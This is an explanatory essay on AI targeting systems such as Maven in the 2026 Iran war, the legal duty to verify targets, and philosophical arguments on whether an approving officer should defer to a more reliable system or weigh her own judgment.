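# Deference to a reliable targeting system and the abdication of lethal judgment

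## The targeting system, the officer and the decision to strike

A targeting system is software that finds, ranks or recommends military targets for a human to approve. It uses data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications. For example, it might report that a vehicle at a given location is probably a missile launcher and list the aircraft that could reach it. Each target it proposes is called a nomination, and the person who must approve a strike on that target is the approving officer. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets with no further human act, a targeting system requires at least one human decision before force is used. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) draws this distinction.

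Armed forces turned to such software because they collect far more data than people can review. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to work through this backlog with AI. NATO acquired a version of the resulting software in 2025, and Israel has used its own systems, including Gospel and Lavender.

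A targeting system may come to be right more often than the officer who checks it. An officer who then accepts its answer because the system gave it is deferring to the system, much as a patient defers to a doctor. Unlike a patient, who mostly risks their own health, the officer risks other people's lives. Philosophers have argued about when deference is reasonable and whether a decision reached that way still belongs to the person who makes it.

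### From sensor data to approval

Suppose a drone films a truck parked beside a wall. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software of this type, a computer-vision model detects the truck in the video and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The same map displays the system's other data about the place. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version in 2024, according to CSIS. If a radar signal and an intercepted call come from the same spot, the truck begins to look like part of an air-defence battery.

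An operator can now move the detection into a targeting workflow. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who described this step in a demonstration as "left click, right click, left click". An algorithm then proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons, and the operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects.

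On paper at least, these clicks sit within a slower procedure. In the NATO version, as Sari describes it, staff gather the intelligence on a candidate target into a folder, and a quality check tests how accurate and current it is. The next step is validation, a formal review of whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. A validated target goes onto a list, staff nominate it for the coming period of operations, and the commander approves it or leaves it off. Just before the attack, the people carrying it out must still make a positive identification, which means confirming that what is in front of them is the target in the folder.

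Some targets turn up too late for all this. For them doctrine has a compressed procedure, "dynamic targeting", in which one person with the authority to engage settles legality, the estimate of collateral damage and the final approval together, often within a single small team. (Doctrine reserves the word "nomination" for one step of the longer procedure. The wider sense, any target that a system puts forward for approval, covers both.)

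Rozouvan, who spoke in May 2026 to representatives of Palantir, the company behind Maven, reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that militaries can automate more of the chain, until a person only approves the target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on from a phone or tablet. Even with a full staff, approving officers cannot review 179 sources in the minutes they have, so they judge a summary and whatever imagery they choose to open.

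### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began a large air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US called its part Operation Epic Fury. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a girls' school in Minab. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that on 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 for command and control and 1,500 for air defence. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, compared the opening days with earlier campaigns and found that no US or Israeli campaign in recent decades had hit as many targets a day. Israel hit about half as many at the start of its bombardment of Gaza in 2023.

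Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the American pace settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks. The White House total of 13,000 targets over 38 days is consistent with this, at about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. On the first day the rate was one every minute and a half. These averages show how many targets someone had to approve, but not how long any one officer had for each, because many officers work at once and staff had presumably prepared much of the first day's list before the war.

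It is less clear how the software shaped particular decisions. According to Klare, commanders could use it to generate lists of targets by type (such as radar stations or senior commanders), rank the targets by strategic importance, and get new lists within minutes of receiving damage reports. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), written in the first weeks of the war, cautioned that Maven's exact role was unclear, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on its performance. The published numbers count targets struck and hours saved, which isn't enough to work out how often a nomination was correct.

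Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, reports that he also said AI had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, and the worry comes from their combination. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to secure human control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, calls the time operators have for review "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, but gives no measurement.

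The war continued after the 38 days. American strikes resumed on 26 June (Sampson, 2026, *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites*), and by 23 July they had continued for 13 nights in a row (Singh, 2026, *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran*). That same month Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. The fighting was still going on in late November, when O'Connor repeated this. A force that has used up its prepared list will probably rely more on targets it finds during the fighting, which have the least information in their folders. Meanwhile, Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

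### Three questions in one approval

An officer who approves a nomination, perhaps with one click, affirms three things at once: that the system has correctly identified the object or person, that it is a lawful target, and that the strike's probable harm to civilians is acceptable.

On the night of the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near his compound in Barisha, Syria, that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the survivor later said he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is telling the truth, Maven still correctly detected a vehicle, but that detection did not establish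 whether the men inside were fighters.

The first question is one of fact, and someone can in principle check the answer afterwards. The second involves both fact and law. A correctly identified apartment block can still be a lawful target if an enemy headquarters operates from its basement, but it stops being one when the headquarters moves out. The third requires a forecast of how many people will be there and how far the blast will reach, and then a judgment about whether that much harm is too much for what the strike would gain. A later inspection of the site can prove that the truck was a launcher, but it can't prove that judgment right or wrong.

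Sari holds that verification has to come first, because weighing civilian harm against military gain presupposes that the target is a military objective. A mistake about what the target is therefore affects the answers to both later questions.

### The duties to verify, to resolve doubt and to take precautions

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the duty to verify targets is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the rules in roughly the order of the three questions: attackers may aim only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives; incidental harm to civilians may not be excessive relative to the expected military advantage; and attackers must take all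 feasible precautions to spare civilians.

Under Article 57, anyone who plans an attack or makes the decision to launch it must "do everything feasible to verify" two things: the target is a military objective, and the Protocol does not prohibit attacking it. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one already assessed. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives must still check that the object on the screen is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. The duty lasts until the attack begins, so placing a target on an approved list does not discharge it. The British military manual applies the duty to anyone with discretion in how an attack is carried out, which includes an approving officer who is free to refuse.

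"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. An officer who did what was practicable but was still wrong has not broken the rule.

Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 requires the attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that things that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not in military use. How much doubt triggers these presumptions is disputed. In Sari's survey, the ICRC's commentary is at one end, calling for more information even where doubt is slight. Britain speaks of "substantial doubt", Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain want reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief in good faith. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold,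 because the certainty an attacker needs varies with the military advantage and the danger of a misidentification, a view that leaves much to the judgment of the person deciding.

The remaining precautions concern the strike itself. Attackers must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect incidental harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. They must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians before an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it.

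### A building and eight minutes

In an invented case, a targeting system nominates a two-storey building at the edge of a town as a rocket store. The approving officer has eight minutes before the only aircraft within reach must turn back for fuel. Her screen lists the grounds for the nomination: trucks came at night on four of the past six days, there are long crates under a tarpaulin, and a phone linked to a rocket unit has twice been at the address. The estimated civilian harm is two to four people in the neighbouring houses.

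She opens the imagery and reads it differently. The crates could be bundles of pipe, and the trucks could be delivering to a builders' yard before the heat of the day. In the morning picture, several people at the gate look to her like customers in a queue.

If she is right, all three answers are wrong. The building is a shop, the presumption for civilian objects protects it, and the people at the gate are civilians whom the estimate left out. But she has reason to doubt her own identification, because she knows that in trials on buildings the system identified nine in ten correctly and officers eight in ten. She cannot examine the phone data herself in the time she has. Another drone pass would help, but it would take twenty minutes. If she rejects the nomination and the rockets are there, someone may fire them tonight at people she is supposed to protect.

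In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson describes a commander who faces a similar choice. Her software recommends a plan that looks wrong to her, and she must decide whether to trust the AI or herself. He notes that if she follows her own judgment, she can defend the decision by accepted military standards, but she may give up a decisive advantage that the software detected and she did not. Simpson's commander is choosing a plan of action, whereas the officer with the building is deciding whether particular people may die, so a mistake in either direction leads to deaths.

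Suppose she approves because she knows the trials, believes they cover buildings like this one, and thinks she is more likely to have misread a picture than the system is to have erred. She would have refused if she had seen a red crescent on the roof. Or suppose she approves because the nominations have seemed fine all week and thirty more are waiting. In both cases the log records the same click and the same building is destroyed. When is following the system an exercise of the officer's own judgment, and when does it replace that judgment?

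## Deferring, weighing evidence, obeying and using an instrument

The words "do this" can be a general's command or a doctor's advice. Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Counsell*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), used them as his chief example of how wording can mislead. A man commands, he wrote, when he says them "without expecting other reason than the Will of him that sayes it". A man counsels when he argues from the benefit to the listener. Hobbes concluded that people can have a duty to obey commands, for instance because they have promised to, but never to follow counsel, since anyone who ignores good advice hurts only himself.

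That last step does not fit the approving officer. If she ignores good advice about the building at the edge of the town, the rockets (if there are any) land on other people. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, rejects the step for everyday cases too, because a patient may owe it to his family to take his doctor's advice. It is still advice, because the duty comes from what he owes his family. A commander with the necessary standing, by contrast, creates a duty by declaring that the listener has one. So an officer could have a duty to follow a very reliable targeting system even though the system has no power to give her orders.

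Philosophers distinguish practical authority from theoretical authority. A person has practical authority if directing others to act gives them a reason to do so, as when a colonel orders a convoy onto the coast road. A source has theoretical authority if its word is a reason for belief, as when a forecaster reports that the inland road will flood. A targeting system's nomination is a proposal that the officer may reject, so if the system has any authority, it is theoretical.

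To defer to a source is to settle a question by its answer because that source gave it. If the officer goes through the grounds on her screen (the trucks at night, the crates, the phone) and they convince her that the building is a rocket store, she agrees with the system but does not defer to it. Similarly, a pupil who follows a proof to the end is not deferring to the teacher. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, finds the same feature in commands and calls it content-independence. A parent who sends a child to bed "because I told you to" is relying on who is speaking, and the same message from a stranger would not bind the child. Adams adds that it is often rational to defer to people who have no standing to demand it, as a traveller does when he asks a local for the right platform and follows the answer without having been ordered to.

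### Reasons that replace other reasons

Deferring has to change how the officer treats her own view that the crates could be pipe. Most of this literature is a critical response to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of how it does so.

People weigh most reasons against each other. In Adams's example, a colleague's request to come to a meeting is a reason to go, but other work may outweigh it. If the boss orders the same employee to attend, the other work no longer counts. Raz explained this with preemptive reasons, which replace some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed with them. On his account, an order is both a reason to do something and a reason not to act on some of the considerations against it.

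Owens gives the case of an officer who orders a soldier to confiscate a car. Taking it will inconvenience the motorist and may make the town resent the army. These are real reasons to leave the car alone, but the soldier should not act on them. McMyler (2014) points out in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that Raz lets subordinates deliberate about such reasons as much as they like and restricts only what they act on. The order does not exclude every reason, however. If someone needs the car to save the owner's life, the soldier must take that into account.

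Raz rejects the alternative of just giving the order a great deal of weight, because the soldier would then be double counting, weighing both the order and the reasons behind it. Under Raz's service conception, authority is legitimate when it helps its subjects do what they already have reason to do, so the officer should have weighed the motorist's trouble and the town's resentment before giving the order. A soldier who sets these against the order counts them a second time, and one who adds the army's shortage of cars as a further reason to comply counts the shortage twice.

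People make the same mistake with evidence. The phone linked to a rocket unit is one of the grounds for the nomination. If the officer treats the nomination as strong evidence and then adds the phone as further evidence, she counts the phone twice and will be surer than she should be.

*Against Deference to Authority* questions whether Raz's premises support his view that an authority's directive should replace a person's own reasons. If the point of authority is better results, then an automatic habit of obeying the state, which people break when something is plainly wrong, is likely to do better than setting their other reasons aside. This is plausible for law, the paper's subject, since a driver who stops at red lights out of habit will usually notice an ambulance behind him. It is less reassuring for targeting, because people break a habit only when they notice something wrong, and a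 builders' yard that the software has mistaken for a rocket store may look much like the other targets nominated that week.

Raz thought that expert advice also preempts, because to benefit from it a person has to let it replace their own assessment of the evidence. McMyler doubts that this is coherent and tentatively concludes that there are no preemptive reasons for belief in Raz's sense. A preemptive reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, and belief has no obvious counterpart. Whether the building is a rocket store depends on facts about the building, and "I should ignore my own reading of the picture" is not one of them. The difficulty is smaller for an approving officer than for someone who only wants to know the truth, because approval is an action. She can still think that the crates look like pipe and decline to act on that impression.

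### Trusting a person and reading a gauge

McMyler's other objection bears more directly on software. A driver might let a GPS device's directions replace her own sense of the route, or someone might let a thermometer's reading replace his feeling that the room is cold. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who extended Raz's account to belief, accepts that instruments can provide preemptive reasons in this way. But the driver isn't obeying the GPS device, even if she sometimes talks as though she were. If an instrument can provide such reasons, then preemption can't be what distinguishes submitting to another person's judgment. Raz's account was meant to explain that submission, since he describes his subject in *The Problem of Authority* as how anyone could justify subjecting one's will to that of another.

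Raz could reply that only agents exercise authority, because giving an order is an intentional act. McMyler grants that this follows from Raz's definitions. But he objects that Raz's defence of authority, that it helps people conform to their reasons, would work just as well for a device, so it doesn't explain why agency matters.

McMyler proposes that authority divides responsibility for the answer. He draws on Zagzebski's account of telling, in which someone who tells another person something asks to be trusted and in return takes on part of the responsibility for what the listener comes to believe. If a climate scientist tells a neighbour that people are causing most of the warming, the neighbour can refer a sceptic to her, and if she was careless, the fault is partly hers. A thermometer cannot share responsibility, because only agents can bear it. Its owner may treat the reading as final,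 but he is solely responsible for relying on it.

This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that preemption can occur without shared responsibility. Deference, as defined above, requires only that another source's answer settles the question, and the source may be a person who is responsible for the answer or a device that can't be.

### What kind of source a targeting system is

A targeting system looks like an advisor. Its output answers the question the officer has to settle, and often comes with a list of grounds. Hobbes set out what makes a good counsellor, and on some of his tests the software does well. He wanted long experience of the particular business and access to the relevant intelligence, and few officers could match a system that draws on 179 data sources. He even allowed that where there are infallible rules, as geometry supplies for building, someone who has learnt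 the rule gives better counsel than someone with all the experience in the world. (Nobody has such a rule for telling rocket stores from builders' yards.)

Other tests are harder to meet. Hobbes wanted a counsellor's interests to be compatible with those of the person he advises. Software has no interests, though the company that sells it does. Hobbes also preferred to hear advisors one at a time, because he could interrupt them and examine their reasons. The officer can read that there are long crates under a tarpaulin, but with eight minutes and a fixed list of grounds, she may have no way to find out why the system classed them as rocket crates. If the classification is wrong, there is no advisor to hold to account.

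Perhaps the people who built and certified the system are the advisors, and the software only passes on their advice. McMyler mentions in a note that instruments might derive authority from their designers. This works well for a road sign. Whoever put up the sign knew how far it was to the next town, and a driver who trusts the sign is trusting them. But nobody at the software company knew anything about the building at the edge of the town. In this respect a nomination is more like a thermometer reading, since the thermometer's maker never knew the temperature of the room.

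The certifiers did, however, tell the officer that in trials on buildings the system identified nine in ten correctly. That is testimony, and they share responsibility for her believing it. They bear part of the blame for a wrongful strike if they ran the trials carelessly, but if they ran them well and the system has simply misidentified this building, they have nothing to retract. So the officer who follows the nomination relies on people for the claim that the system is reliable, and on an instrument for the claim that this building is a rocket store, which no expert has vouched for. If an institution declared that it answers for every identification the system makes, a nomination would be closer to that institution's own testimony. Without such a declaration, an officer who explains a strike by pointing to the nomination has explained her belief about the target, but has not passed responsibility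 for that belief to anyone else.

### Better results and the right to command

Raz's normal justification thesis sets the condition that a person conforms better to reason by following the authority than by acting on their own judgment. If the system is better than the officer at identifying buildings, the thesis can seem to give it a right to be followed. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that no advantage of this sort could give it that right.

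McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, describes Darwall's counterexample to Raz. Darwall has good reason to save for his retirement, he would do it better by following a financial expert's directives, and there are no sufficient reasons against following them. Raz's condition seems to hold, yet the expert has no right to his obedience. If he ignores her, he may be a fool, but he has not broken a duty to her. Darwall's *The Second Person Standpoint* contrasts this with a private whose sergeant has ordered push-ups. If the order is valid, the private is accountable to the sergeant for doing them, and by refusing he in some sense wrongs the sergeant. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, concludes that the benefits of treating someone as an authority are the wrong kind of reason for thinking that she is one, just as a bribe to believe it will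 rain tomorrow gives someone a motive to believe it but is no evidence of rain. He agrees with Raz that orders preempt other reasons, but he thinks they do so because the subordinate is accountable for complying.

Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agreed that the financial expert has no practical authority, but replied that she does not meet Raz's own condition for it either. Her authority is theoretical. Once she has named a fund and Darwall believes her because she is an expert, he knows which fund to choose as well as she does, and he gains nothing more by treating her advice as an order. Practical authority matters more when the directive itself changes what people should do, as when a legislator decides which side of the road everyone will drive on. McBride finds a second requirement in Raz's reply, that the person who is to follow an authority must be able to know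 that the authority knows better.

Much of this dispute does not apply to a source that only advises. Nobody needs to show that a targeting system has a right to obedience, and an officer who rejects a nomination does not wrong the software. If she wrongs anyone, she wrongs the people the rockets hit. But a version of the second requirement still applies. Even if a system were better than every officer in the force, she would have no good reason to defer to it if she had no way to know this.

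McBride notes that in the financial case Raz treats the expert's advice as conditional: if Darwall is going to invest in a pension fund, it should be this one. To tell him outright to invest, she would need to know far more. A nomination similarly supports the claim that if the force is going to strike rocket stores tonight, this building is one. Trials on buildings can support that claim, but they are no evidence about whether the strike would justify the deaths of two to four neighbours.

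### Four officers and one building

An officer who *weighs* the nomination as evidence combines it with her own reading of the picture. Suppose that before anyone looks, the building is as likely to be a rocket store as a shop. Suppose also that the system and the officer each recognise shops as well as they recognise rocket stores, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The system is right nine times in ten, so its nomination counts nine to one in favour of a rocket store. The officer is right eight times in ten, so her reading of the building as a shop counts four to one against. The combined odds are nine to four, or about 69%. If she wants at least an 80% chance before she approves a strike, she rejects this one. But if she forgets that the phone is already part of the nomination and adds it again at, say, three to one, the odds rise to 27 to four, or about 87%, and this double counting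 leads her to approve the strike.

An officer who *defers* has the same two readings but uses the system's nomination in place of her own. She works with the system's 90%, so the identification passes the 80% test. She still has her impression of pipes and customers, but she doesn't act on it. She still has to decide whether the strike would be lawful and whether the harm to the neighbours is acceptable, unless she defers on those questions too.

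Another officer uses the system as an *instrument*. She has the software measure the crates and list when the trucks arrived. If the crates are two metres long and the rockets in the area are three metres long, she rejects the nomination, whatever its ranking. She doesn't check the measurement, so she defers to the system on the length of the crates, in the thin sense in which anyone defers to a tape measure, but she works out for herself what the building is.

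The officer who *obeys* approves what the system nominates because her colonel has ordered her to. She may have no opinion about the building, or even think the system is probably wrong, just as a soldier may confiscate a car while thinking it pointless. Deferring is different because it requires her to accept the system's answer, at least for the purpose of the decision.

### When a superior orders officers to follow the system

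Owens's account suggests, contrary to Hobbes, that counsel does not necessarily become command when someone covenants to follow it. A patient who has promised his insurance company to follow his doctor's advice must follow it, but the doctor still can't give him orders, and he can't shift the blame for keeping his promise onto anyone else. Similarly, if the officers on a shift agree among themselves to accept every building the system nominates, each remains fully answerable for what she approves.

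On Owens's view, someone who obeys a binding order, such as the colonel's, transfers responsibility for the act to the superior, whereas a request or advice would at most lead the two to share it. The soldier who took the car can therefore send the angry motorist to the officer who ordered it. But Owens holds that subordinates are still responsible for accepting the order, which includes checking that the superior has not exceeded their remit or demanded something unconscionable, and that "just obeying orders" does not excuse an atrocity. Subordinates are also responsible for whatever the order leaves open, such as which car to take when the order is only to confiscate one.

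Much therefore depends on what the colonel orders. If the order is to treat the system's identifications of buildings as final, the colonel is responsible for that reliance, and the officer is still responsible for her judgment about the neighbours. If the order is to approve every nominated building, she can judge only whether to obey, and the order comes close to the limits Owens describes and may cross them. The colonel also cannot cancel the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

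Commanders may also leave it unclear whether they have given an order. Hobbes observed that when the leader of an army exhorts his men, he is giving commands in the softer tone of counsel. A colonel who "encourages" officers to trust the system may get the same approvals as one who orders them to. But if he only encouraged them, the officers cannot refer the dead men's families to him to answer for the deaths, so they have good reason to ask whether he gave an order.

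Raz's case for setting reasons aside assumes that the person in authority has already weighed them. The officer who ordered the car confiscated could consider the motorist and the town beforehand. A colonel who gave a standing order last month to accept the system's identifications has never seen this building, which weakens the case for obeying even if the order is clear and lawful. The system has processed the trucks, the crates and the phone, but its estimate of civilian harm covers only the neighbouring houses. Only the approving officer has noticed what may be a queue of customers at the gate, and if she obeys by setting her own reading aside, no one weighs it.

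## Whether a more reliable source should replace one's own judgment

An officer who defers puts the system's answer in place of her own. The main defence of doing this is the track-record argument, which has three steps:

1. On questions of this kind, the source is right more often than the person consulting it.
2. If she mixes in her own view, she will sometimes end up with a different answer from the source's, and in those cases the source is more likely to be right. Mixing therefore makes her less accurate.
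3. So she should adopt the source's answer outright.

Suppose a tourist who looks at the morning sky can correctly predict whether it will rain six days out of ten, while the forecast is correct nine days out of ten. If he overrules the forecast whenever he disagrees with it, he will be wrong more often than if he always followed it.

Raz made the argument about authority in general. He wrote that when he endorses an authority's judgment, his rate of mistakes falls to the authority's, and he thought this would happen only if he let that judgment preempt his own entirely. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the debate, traces the argument to this passage.

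Raz's normal justification thesis uses the same comparison to test an authority's legitimacy, namely whether people conform better to reason by following the authority than by acting on their own judgment. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out two further conditions. The independence condition requires that conforming to reason matter more than deciding for oneself, as it does when the question is whether a building holds rockets. The dependence condition requires that the authority's commands come from its own attempt to weigh the subject's reasons.

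Kirby finds Raz less consistent on the requirement that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because parts of Raz's work suggest otherwise. But Kirby argues that Raz needs the requirement if people who follow an authority are still relying on their own judgment, because they use that judgment to identify the authority.

Zagzebski applied the argument to belief. She holds that a person should treat someone as an authority when she conscientiously judges that adopting that authority's belief is more likely to give her the truth than working it out herself. In a second version, the aim is a belief that will survive her own conscientious reflection. The authority's belief then replaces all her other reasons on the question. This goes further than Raz, who, as Kirby notes, let people keep relying on reasons that favour what an order requires. If the officer already thought,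 because of the crates, that the building was a rocket store, then on Zagzebski's view she should stop relying on the crates once the system agrees with her.

### A system that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a targeting system identifies buildings correctly 95% of the time and the officer does so 70% of the time. Before anyone looks, a building is as likely to be a rocket store as a shop, and each is as accurate with rocket stores as with shops. Their mistakes are independent, so she is no more likely to misread a building when the system has misread it.

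Of 1,000 buildings that the system nominates as rocket stores, 950 are rocket stores and 50 are shops. The officer looks at each building, agrees with 665 of the correct nominations and doubts the other 285. She recognises 35 of the shops and mistakes 15 for rocket stores. The system is therefore right about 285 of the 320 nominations she doubts (89%) and 665 of the 680 she agrees with (98%).

Calculating with odds gives the same result. If the prior odds are even, the system's answer counts 19 to one in favour of a rocket store and her doubt counts seven to three against, so the combined odds are 57 to seven in favour. Her doubt could then reverse the verdict only if she were more reliable than the system.

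This supports the second step of the argument. Suppose she overruled the system in one out of every five disagreements, without being able to tell which ones it had got wrong. She would overrule 64 nominations, rejecting 57 correct ones and catching seven mistakes, and her accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%. If she wants only the answer more likely to be true, she should accept the system's answer every time.

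But she also needs to know how likely each nomination is to be correct. If she replaces her own view with the system's, she will be 95% confident about every nomination. That figure is an average, too high for the 320 she doubts and too low for the 680 she agrees with. If a strike requires 90% confidence, she should hold back on all 320, even though she expects the system to be right about most of them.

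The even prior odds also matter. If only one building in ten in the area is a rocket store, the same system still classifies 95% of all buildings correctly, but only 68% of those it nominates are rocket stores, because it has many more shops to misread. When the officer doubts a nomination there, the chance that it is correct drops to just under half, so the officer's doubt can reverse the system's verdict even though the officer is less reliable.

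### Evidence the source may not have

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey defends the total-evidence view, which holds that an expert's word is strong evidence but that people should weigh it with their own evidence. Jäger counts her among the critics who think preemption is never the right response. He and Katherine Dormandy are more moderate, and allow preemption when, for instance, a person has no idea about the question and knows that the authority is very reliable.

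One of their objections is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, he decided to pass point A at 9,500 feet and go on to B. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by way of C and D, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually did as he was told. The instructor was surely the better pilot, but he may still not have considered whatever led his pupil to choose 9,500 feet.

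In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann argues for preemption using the example of a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. His view conflicts with her everyday experience, but Einstein had the same experience and took it into account far more skillfully than she can. If she weighs her own experience alongside his verdict, she will end up at least slightly away from his position, and she has every reason to think that any such departure is a mistake.

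Constantin and Grundmann, in a paper also called *Epistemic Authority*, describe this as undercutting defeat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that some evidence does not support what it seems to support. A person who sees widgets that look red and then learns that they are under a red lamp can no longer use their apparent colour as evidence that they are red, however vivid it is. Constantin and Grundmann argue that an authority's belief has a similar effect because it gives the layperson reason to think that someone better at evaluating her evidence has already done so.

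Grundmann attaches conditions, however. An expert's judgment does not preempt evidence that the layperson has reason to think the expert lacks. Preemption also does not apply if the layperson has reason to think the expert's judgment rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that several answers to the same evidence are equally rational. He expects these cases to be rare with human experts, but they may be common with targeting systems. The officer at the edge of the town thinks the people at the gate are customers in a queue. If the system cannot recognise a queue, it has not already taken that evidence into account.

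Constantin and Grundmann also have a reply for cases in which the layperson's method is at least as good as the expert's. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. They agree that he should weigh what he saw, but say that the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose her authority on the question even if the layperson did see the comet, which seems odd because her prediction would have been right. Both sides agree that the layperson may rely on what he sees. For the officer, the useful question is whether she can see the people at the gate as well as the system can.

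The calculation above assumed that the officer and the system make mistakes independently, so her own reading gave her information that the system's answer did not include. Sara's experience, by contrast, adds nothing to Einstein's verdict. If the officer were in Sara's position, a nomination would be 95% likely to be correct whether or not she agreed, and she would lose nothing by setting her own view aside. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which case is normal.

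### When the source agrees, and when its answer looks absurd

Dormandy's main objection concerns cases where someone has a good reason of her own to believe something and then learns that an authority believes it too. If the two reasons are independent and neither makes the other less likely, Dormandy argues, together they support the belief better than the authority's word alone. In the example, the nomination alone supports 95% confidence, and the nomination with the officer's agreement supports 98%. An officer who gave up her own reason would also have nothing to fall back on if the system later turned out to be faulty.

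Defenders of preemption reply that this counts the same reason twice, because the authority has probably used it already. Jäger answers that "the crates are there" and "the system believes this is a rocket store partly because of the crates" are different facts, so he sees no obstacle to adding them. Even though the facts differ, adding them is still double counting if the system has already given the crates their proper weight. Dormandy's argument works for the officer only if the officer has a reason the nomination leaves out.

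Lackey raises a different case, in which an authority's answer is obviously false. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life, the patient should conclude that something is wrong with the doctor. But if the doctor's word has replaced all the patient's own reasons about medicine, he seems to have no grounds left for objecting. Zagzebski thinks he can withdraw his judgment that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann replies that this would let the patient's own reasons overturn the doctor's authority after that authority had already deprived them of any weight. On his view, the patient can rely only on evidence from outside the expert's domain, such as the disagreement of other doctors or a contradiction in what this one says. Grundmann accepts that the apparent absurdity of an answer is not in itself a reason to reject it. A beginner in logic should believe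 his instructor when she tells him that an argument is valid, even if he finds that absurd.

Deferring to the system is hard to accept if it nominates what looks to the officer exactly like a school at morning break. There is also a statistical reason to resist deferring, because her 70% is an average over easy and difficult pictures. Suppose that when she is certain she is looking at a school, she is right 99 times in 100, and the system is still right 95% of the time on such pictures. Then her certainty counts 99 to one for a school and the nomination 19 to one against, so the building is about 84% likely to be a school. She is more reliable than the system on this picture despite being less reliable in general, which a comparison of averages can't rule out. This depends on her having a record of being right when she feels certain, and the 84% would change if the system also did better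 on easy pictures.

Arnon Keren defends preemption by appeal to trust. He argues that a speaker who tells someone something invites her trust, and that trusting means not taking precautions against the speaker's being wrong. A listener who still weighs her own reasons is taking such precautions, so she isn't really trusting. Jäger replies that this leaves open whether it is rational to trust in that way, and that trust comes in degrees, so a listener can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. His reply applies especially well to an approving officer, because the law requires her to take all feasible precautions, which leaves little room for trust that consists in taking none.

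### Sources that give no reasons

Scholars disagree about whether AI systems can be authorities at all. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that they can. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that some systems may qualify, at least if authority depends on being in a better position to know and not on having beliefs or intending to communicate them. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that large language models can't be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that predictive accuracy, however high, doesn't give a system genuine expertise.

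Whether a system is an authority matters less here than it may seem, because the 95% and 70% calculation would come out the same for a thermometer. Someone can also accept that a system is an authority without accepting preemption, the view that its answers replace other reasons. Jäger lists Hauswald himself, for his earlier work, and Lackey among those who think that preemption is never right.

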